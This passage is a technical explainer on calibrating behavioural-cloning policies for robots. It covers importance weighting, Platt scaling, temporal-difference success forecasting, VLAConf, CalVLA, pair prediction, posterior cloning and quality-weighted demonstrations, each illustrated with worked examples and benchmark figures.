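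They then compared a neural network with a nearest-neighbour model, which estimates the doctors' choices from those made for similar patients. The data were hospital records of patients with sepsis, and each action was one of 25 dose combinations of two drugs. The neural network was sometimes overconfident, and it did worst on the sickest patients, for whom there were fewer data. For these patients, it put about 43% of its probability on the wrong actions, compared with 20% for the nearest-neighbour model. This comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model, because the reference probabilities also came from similar patients.

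Testing the final value estimates avoids that problem. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups, used one group's recordings to estimate the value of the other group's treatment policy, and compared the estimate with the rewards recorded for that second group. When the division was random, the mean squared error was 4.04 with the neural network and 2.48 with the nearest-neighbour model. When the groups differed more in treatment, the errors were 4.65 and 2.04. The nearest-neighbour model's advantage disappeared with a "doubly robust" method, which combines the weights with a separate model of future rewards, because the result depended mostly on the reward model.

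### Why estimated probabilities can beat the true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that value estimates are often more accurate when they use a clone's probabilities, estimated from the same recordings, than when they use the true probabilities.

For example, suppose a demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability, and left earns 1 while right earns 0. Ten recordings contain seven lefts and three rights. A new policy that also chooses evenly has a true value of 0.5. Dividing its probabilities by the demonstrator's true probabilities gives every recording a weight of 1, so the estimate is 0.7. Dividing by the observed frequency of 70% instead gives each left a weight of 0.5/0.7, which corrects for the excess of lefts and makes the estimate exactly 0.5.

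This correction needs several recordings of the same situation. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that letting the estimated behaviour policy depend on more of the past reduces the random error of ordinary importance weighting in large samples but increases its bias in small ones. The proofs also assume that every estimated probability stays above a fixed minimum, so they don't cover a network that has memorised its data and gives almost no probability to the other actions.

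Newer methods try to limit the errors caused by a bad clone. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) fits a smooth curve that predicts rewards from the estimated probabilities, instead of dividing by those probabilities. If a clone gives 0.9 whenever the true probability is 0.25, the curve can largely correct for the error, but it can't distinguish between actions that all get 0.9 from the clone and have quite different true probabilities. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the weights. This reduced the average error in estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of benchmark tasks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a simulated pole-balancing task.

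### Calibration to the demonstrator

Importance weighting uses the probability that the demonstrator would take an action, whether or not the action was good. A perfect clone of evenly random play is therefore ideal for estimating this probability, which is 25% for each action, even though the clone can't perform the task.

High confidence can also be right for this purpose. The true probability that a persistent script goes left ten times in a row is 0.25 × 0.925⁹, or about 12%. A clone that can't infer which way the robot was moving assigns left a 25% probability at every step, which makes the sequence about 130,000 times too unlikely. The copying clone assigns 92.5% to repeating the previous move, so it gives the sequence the correct weight.

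Correcting a clone's confidence to match the task would also make it unsuitable for this use. For the expert that chooses randomly 90% of the time, removing the noise raises the clone's probability for the correct action from 32.5% to 100%. The clone then acts better, but the weight is three times too small whenever the expert took that action.

Even with accurate probabilities, random play is an inefficient source of data. If a new policy always takes one particular action in each state, only about one in a million ten-step recordings of evenly random play would match it. That recording would have a weight of about a million and all the others zero, so even a perfect clone would need many millions of recordings to give a stable estimate.

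## How can confidence be made to track correctness?

A clone's confidence tracks correctness only if something besides the recorded actions shows which behaviour was good, such as a record of which attempts succeeded or a person's ranking of some demonstrations. Methods that use only the recorded actions can make the clone's confidence match the demonstrator's behaviour more closely. This fixes memorisation, but even an accurate model of random play doesn't show which action is correct.

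### Recalibration on observed outcomes

The cheapest repair leaves the policy alone and corrects the number it produces. Platt scaling takes attempts with known outcomes and passes each confidence score c through an S-shaped curve:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + b))

Fitting the calibration curve means choosing a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the outcomes. If attempts with 90% confidence succeed 60% of the time, the curve should map 90% to about 60%.

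The same method works for single actions if someone labels them as correct or incorrect. The table applies it to clones from earlier sections, with four possible actions.

| Clone | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy expert (90% random choices), many visits | 32.5% | nearly 100% |
| Noisy expert (90% random choices), memorised single visits | 100% | 32.5% |
| Evenly random play, many visits | 25% | 25% |
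| Drifting joystick | 70% | 25% |
| Script that redraws its direction every ten steps | 92.5% | 25% |

Every number in the last column is right on average. Recalibration fully repairs the first clone, because its top action was always correct and only its confidence was wrong. For the last three, the designer learns that the clone is bad but not where, since every action gets the same 25%.

Recalibration can't change discrimination if a is positive, because the curve always rises and so keeps the attempts in the same order. (A negative a reverses the order, which would turn OpenVLA's discrimination of 0.449 on the long tasks into 0.551.) If confidence is unrelated to success, attempts succeed at the same rate p whatever their score. The average loss at each score is then −p ln g − (1 − p) ln(1 − g), which is lowest at g = p. The best curve is therefore flat, with a = 0 and b = ln(p/(1 − p)),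 or −1.10 for a success rate of 25%. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are the same for every attempt, so they can't help anyone decide which one to stop.

A low calibration error can hide this problem. When Zollo and Zemel replaced the average token probability with the highest one as the confidence score, UniVLA's average calibration error fell from 0.123 to 0.049, while OpenVLA's rose from 0.170 to 0.251. UniVLA fails 4.4% of the time and OpenVLA 25.1%, so a score of 100% on every attempt would produce errors of 0.044 and 0.251. The highest token probability is evidently almost always close to 100%, and it gives UniVLA a low calibration error only because UniVLA rarely fails.

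Correcting confidence separately for each dimension of movement is more flexible than using a single curve. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the worst. Their method, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate curve for each dimension and averages the results. When fitted on 100 attempts and tested on 400, it consistently had a lower error than a single curve, in some cases by almost 20%.

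Separate curves can also change how attempts rank. Suppose one attempt has 90% confidence in its direction and 60% in its wrist angle, and another has 70% and 95%. The second has the higher average confidence. If only confidence in the direction predicts success, the wrist's curve becomes flat and the first attempt ranks higher. But if no dimension's confidence predicts success, all seven curves are flat and the forecast for every attempt is again the average success rate.

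Zollo and Zemel also tested prompt ensembles, which address a different fault. A robot's confidence may depend on whether the instruction says "pick up" or "grasp", so a language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, the policy computes a confidence for each, and the average becomes the forecast. The robot still acts on the original wording. Without any outcome labels, this method reduced OpenVLA's calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The Brier scores improved much less, for example from 0.207 to 0.197 on Goal.

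Huang and colleagues later combined the prompt ensemble with Platt scaling and applied it to OpenVLA-OFT during task attempts. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared, 0.028, and a Brier score of 0.165. But the policy succeeded 77.7% of the time, so always forecasting each suite's average success rate would have scored 0.173 at worst. The prompt ensemble was therefore hardly better than a constant forecast for each suite. It also doesn't apply to a clone of random play that receives no instruction.

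Outcome labels also go out of date when the robot's surroundings change. Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt curve for each test suite with altered objects, lighting and cameras. A robot in a new building would also need new attempts, including some failures, because the best-fitting curve for successes alone would forecast a 100% chance of success for everything.

### Training a forecast of success

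Designers can train a second network to forecast success instead of correcting the clone's confidence. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example of why this requires data on outcomes. In a two-step task, the first step determines whether the task succeeds, and in the second the expert flips a coin between two harmless actions. A perfect clone always succeeds, but it has only 50% confidence in its second action. A robot arm might learn the same kind of uncertainty from people who idly open and close an empty gripper. Even with an expert's action for every state, nobody could tell from the actions alone that this uncertainty doesn't affect success.

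Partway through an attempt, the forecast that minimises the Brier score is the share of attempts with the same history that end in success, because the average minimises squared error. This share is also the policy's Q-value if success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Forecasting success is therefore the value-estimation problem that reinforcement learning has studied for decades, and the same methods apply.

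The simplest method trains every forecast in an attempt towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning trains each forecast towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome y:

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here hₜ is the history up to step t and T is the last step. The forecasts f(hₜ₊₁) come from a copy of the network that stays fixed between periodic updates, because otherwise the targets would shift with every training step.

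Suppose 100 attempts reach the same firm grasp and 80 of them succeed. One of the failures began from an unusual position. Training on outcomes pulls the forecast chance of success from that position towards 0% because of one unlucky attempt. Temporal-difference learning pulls it towards 80% because the attempt reached the firm grasp. This improvement depends on an accurate forecast for the firm grasp, since any error in it spreads to the forecasts for earlier positions.

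Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained forecasters on some tasks, tested them on others, and averaged the results over 21 ways of dividing the tasks. The table shows results for OpenVLA on the long LIBERO tasks, where it succeeds about half the time. Always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Input to the forecast | Training target | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
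| Average token probability | none | 0.364 | 0.48 |
| Sequence of token probabilities | final outcome | 0.206 | 0.72 |
| Sequence of token probabilities | next forecast | 0.197 | 0.73 |
| Policy's internal activity | final outcome | 0.255 | 0.69 |
| Policy's internal activity | next forecast | 0.218 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement here came from outcome labels rather than temporal-difference learning. On a real robot arm, the choice of target mattered more, reducing the Brier score from 0.344 to 0.192 for forecasts from token probabilities. Better calibration also didn't guarantee a better ranking, since the Brier score improved in the last two rows while discrimination fell.

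The token probabilities held useful information, even though ranking attempts by their plain average did no better than chance. A network that reads the probabilities in sequence can learn which dimensions matter and when, much as Tang and colleagues did by hand with sliding windows.

For a clone of random play, such a forecast would be accurate but usually low. If the clone reaches its goal in 2% of attempts, the forecast should start at about 2% and rise when the robot happens to get close to the goal. Always forecasting 2% would already give an excellent Brier score of about 0.02, so the forecast's score would need to be compared with that baseline.

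The forecast can also improve the policy's actions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA propose several actions, simulated one step of each, and carried out the one with the highest forecast of success. They report a 15% increase in its success rate. This method requires an accurate simulator. Each forecast also assumes that the same policy will choose all the later actions, so it can undervalue a route that needs more skill than the policy has, as in the earlier example of the two doors.

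### VLAConf and CalVLA

Failures on a real robot can be expensive or dangerous to collect. VLAConf, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs fewer of them because it trains its measure of familiarity, described earlier, on successful demonstrations. It then uses labelled successes and failures only to fit the two parameters of a Platt curve.

Its familiarity score also depends on the time step, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the arm has lifted. Without the time step, the Brier score during attempts rose from 0.107 to 0.166 for OpenVLA-OFT and from 0.067 to 0.088 for π0.5, a policy with continuous actions.

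The results on a real arm are weaker than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues describe the confidence signal as informative over 151 attempts at three tasks, but a constant forecast of each task's success rate would have had a lower Brier score on all three:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
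| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Choosing the constant in hindsight gives it an advantage, and the samples are small. VLAConf might still rank the attempts well, but the paper gives no discrimination score for the real arm.

When random play replaces the successful demonstrations, familiarity is no longer a sign of success, but the outcome labels should reveal the problem. The Platt curve can only lower the forecast as familiarity falls, or stay flat. The best fit is therefore flat if familiar states lead to success as often as other states do, or less often.

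CalVLA, by Godwin, changes the policy's own probabilities. It pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the way through. The loss for a pair with confidences c₊ (success) and c₋ (failure) is

(max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋))²

If the policy has 85% confidence in the successful attempt and 80% in the failed one, the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The loss reaches zero when the gap is 20 percentage points. The training data consisted of 11,378 pairs from 162 successes and 188 failures.

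CalVLA raised discrimination but slightly lowered task success. Godwin suggests that its training loss may penalise correct actions, because a failed attempt can contain many good moves. A linear readout of the unchanged policy's internal activity ranked attempts less well than CalVLA, but the 95% interval for the difference in discrimination, −0.01 to 0.20, includes zero. The readout needs the same labels and can't lower task success, so it seems the safer choice until a larger test shows whether CalVLA ranks attempts better.

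| Method | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Alters the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | not needed | not needed | no |
| Platt scaling | labelled | labelled | no |
| Temporal-difference calibration | labelled | labelled | no |
| VLAConf | demonstrations, plus some labelled attempts | a few, labelled | no |
| CalVLA | labelled | labelled, same tasks | yes |

If a policy cloned from random play never succeeds at a task, it provides no pairs for CalVLA on that task and gives the other methods only failures to learn from.

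### Predicting pairs of actions

When a clone gives left 50%, the demonstrator may really flip a coin there, or the clone may be unable to tell two situations apart. An ensemble whose members share the same blind spot doesn't reveal which. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, separate the two cases by asking the demonstrator twice:

1. For each state, collect two actions that the demonstrator chose independently.
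2. Train a network to predict the first action from the state, and the second from the state and the first action together.
3. At test time, compute the probability p₁ of some action from the state alone.
4. Give the network that action as if the demonstrator had just chosen it, and compute the probability p₂ that the demonstrator chooses it again.
5. Calculate V = p₁(p₂ − p₁).

The title comes from a comparison with exams. A student who knows the material gains nothing from seeing a neighbour's answer. Similarly, if a network's prediction changes when it is shown an answer, the network must have lacked some information.

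If the network knows a coin is fair, it gives heads a 50% probability both before and after seeing one head, so V is zero. If there are instead two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network can't tell them apart, it still gives the first flip a 50% probability of heads. But a first head probably came from the 90% kind, so the probability of a second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. V is then 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance between the 50% forecast and either coin's true probability.

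This works because V is a variance. Let q be the demonstrator's true probability of the action, which can vary among the states that the network can't tell apart. A calibrated p₁ is the average of q over those states, and p₁p₂, the probability of seeing the action twice, is the average of q². Subtracting p₁² from p₁p₂ leaves the variance of q. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network calibrated for pairs estimates this variance correctly however the demonstrator behaves.

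The proof doesn't cover a network that has memorised its training pairs. Suppose it memorised left followed by right for one state. It gives left a probability of 100% at first and 0% after seeing left, so V is −1. A variance can't be negative, so in this case the error is at least detectable. To check for memorisation, a designer should test the network on pairs held back from training.

For robots, the main obstacle is getting a second action for the same state. A simulator can restore the state and run the script again, but with human recordings, another person would have to choose an action for the same camera image. Actions from two consecutive frames won't work because they aren't independent.

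How the second action is collected also affects the result. Suppose a script secretly picks the red or blue block with equal probability. If it keeps the same target for the second action, the two actions always match and V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which shows that the clone lacks information. If the script picks a new target each time, V is zero, and the choice of block counts as demonstrator randomness.

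### Knowing the demonstrator without knowing the task

With evenly random play, p₁ and p₂ are both 25%, so V is zero. With the drifting joystick, both are 70% for left, so V is again zero. The network has nothing more to learn about either demonstrator, but its predictions still don't indicate which action is correct.

Using the recordings more cleverly can't change this. Four tasks could differ only in whether left, right, up or down is the correct action in a given state. A random script behaves identically in all four, so its recordings have the same distribution, and so does everything computed from them, including the clone, its ensemble and V. Whichever action the clone picks is correct in one of the four tasks, so its accuracy averages 25% over the four, whatever the method and however long the recordings. This argument doesn't apply to a noisy expert, because its actions depend on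 the task.

Johnson and colleagues also use pairs to detect responses that the demonstrator would never give. In their experiments, the test caught false statements and unsafe actions even though the training data contained no examples of either. The test is useful when the demonstrator is careful, but evenly random play gives every action a positive probability, including driving into a wall, so the test flags nothing.

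*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) examines whether an ensemble's disagreement can be trusted. It calls an ensemble epistemically calibrated if its average forecast is right for every pattern of disagreement. Suppose that in some states all the clones give left 60%, and in others half give it 30% and half give it 90%. The average is 60% in both groups, so the ensemble passes only if the demonstrator goes left 60% of the time in each. If the demonstrator went left only 40% of the time in the second group, the ensemble would fail, even if its forecasts were calibrated overall.

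Hoarau proves that in an ensemble that passes, disagreement adds no information about the outcome beyond the average forecast. So the average is enough if the only goal is to estimate how likely the robot's prediction is to match the demonstrator.

The criterion is easier to check than pair prediction because it needs only one action per state, but it is weaker because it does not test the size of the reported ignorance, as pair prediction does. Let r be the frequency of left in a group of states with the same pattern of disagreement. The average squared distance between the clones' forecasts and r equals the variance of the forecasts plus (average − r)². The criterion requires this distance to equal the variance, which happens whenever the average equals r, however large the variance is. An ensemble could therefore add invented disagreement to random states, keep its averages unchanged and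 still pass.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

Memorisation has a simpler remedy that needs no second action. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, start by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely, then average over the demonstrators in proportion to how well they explain the recordings. For a finite list of states, this gives

π(a | s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + K)

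where N counts visits as before and K is the number of actions. In effect, every action receives one imaginary visit.

With four actions, the new formula gives the recorded action a probability of 40% after a single visit, instead of 100%, and gives each other action 20%. On new recordings of evenly random play, its average loss is 1.44, close to the minimum of 1.39, while ordinary cloning has an infinite loss because it gives three of the actions a probability of zero. As visits accumulate, the imaginary ones have less and less effect, and the two formulas converge. The new formula therefore keeps the drifting joystick's 70% preference for left, as it should, because the estimate is meant to describe what the joystick does.

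The method is meant to prepare a clone for reinforcement learning. A clone that gives an action zero probability never tries it, so it can't learn that the action works. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere solves this but makes behaviour worse in states where the demonstrations were clear. The formula above adds randomness mainly where data are scarce. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture with the ordinary clone keeps the ordinary clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, while still trying every action the demonstrator might take.

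Camera images rarely repeat, so in practice the method uses an ensemble instead of counts. It trains many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predicted actions differ in each state. It then trains the final policy on the recorded actions plus noise of that size.

To improve each policy, they ran it up to 2,000 times per task and used the successes and failures to learn Q-values. The policy then proposed several actions at each step, and the robot took the one with the highest Q-value. The table shows success rates before and after this procedure.

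| Tasks | Ordinary cloning | Equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 LIBERO tasks | 22% → 36% | 21% → 48% | 24% → 63% |
| Lifting a block | 71% → 68% | 68% → 76% | 70% → 81% |
| Moving a can | 43% → 77% | 42% → 82% | 45% → 85% |
| Fitting a square nut | 18% → 54% | 18% → 54% | 18% → 57% |

The advantage was large on LIBERO and small on the square-nut task. On a real robot arm that learned to put toy corn in a pot from ten demonstrations, ordinary cloning rose from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and posterior cloning rose from 7 to 13.

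A further test on block lifting checked whether the posterior clone helped by exploring more varied actions or by offering a wider choice of actions at the end. Success was 83% when the ordinary clone collected the attempts and the posterior clone proposed the final actions, and 29% when the roles were reversed. The benefit therefore came from the wider choice of final actions.

All these demonstrations were purposeful. A policy cloned from plentiful, evenly random play already tries every action, so the formula would add little. With scarce random play, the formula would remove the policy's false certainty about memorised actions, but all knowledge of the task would then have to come from the Q-values, which come from the success labels.

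### Weighting demonstrations by quality

Another approach is to give better demonstrations more weight before training. In some research on mixed demonstrations, "confidence" means this weight.

Suppose 10% of recordings come from a perfect expert and 90% from uniformly random play, and both visit a state equally often. With equal weights and four actions, the clone gives the correct action a probability of 32.5%, the same as for the noisy expert. If each expert recording counts nine times, the two sources have equal influence and this probability rises to 62.5%. If the random recordings get zero weight, it reaches 100%, and the clone's confidence matches its chance of being correct.

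The weights have to come from somewhere. An earlier method, 2IWIL, asks people to give some demonstrations a numerical quality score, trains a network to predict scores for the rest, and imitates each demonstration in proportion to its score. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* asks only for a ranking, since people find it easier to say that one attempt was better than another than to say by how much. Its method repeats three steps:

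1. Make a trial update of the imitating network with the current weights.
2. Check how well the reward function inside the updated network reproduces the known rankings, and adjust the weights to improve the match.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

The network here differs from a plain clone because it learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the weighted demonstrations, and this training also produces a reward function.

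In two simulated tasks, the demonstrations came in equal shares from five policies, ranging from worse than random to optimal, and the researchers ranked 5% of them. The method had the highest average reward in both tasks. Its lead was clear for a reaching arm, but for a four-legged robot its lead over 2IWIL could have been chance (p = 0.14). That lead became significant when the researchers removed the optimal demonstrations. The comparison was somewhat unfair to 2IWIL, which received evenly spaced scores derived from the rankings instead of real quality scores.

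Some methods replace labels with an assumption. One group assumes that most demonstrations are optimal. Another adds noise to demonstrations and assumes that the noisier version is always worse in order to rank them. Both assumptions fail for random play, where most actions are wrong and extra noise makes no difference. Weighting by the clone's own probabilities also fails, because this is the squaring described earlier.

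Even a correct ranking may contain too little information to identify the right actions. The reaching task had 200 demonstrations, so ranking 5% of them means ranking ten. Ten demonstrations can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so a ranking holds about as much information as 22 yes-or-no answers. Specifying which of four actions is correct in 100 unrelated states takes 200 such answers. A small ranking can be enough when skilled demonstrations resemble one another, because it then only has to indicate which group to imitate, but purely random recordings contain no skilled group.

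Weighting whole recordings also can't help if the randomness is spread evenly within them. When a noisy expert makes 90% of its choices at random, every long recording contains roughly the same mix of good and bad actions, so the weights come out nearly equal. Separating the good actions requires judging each step, or visiting the same states often enough for the majority vote to work.
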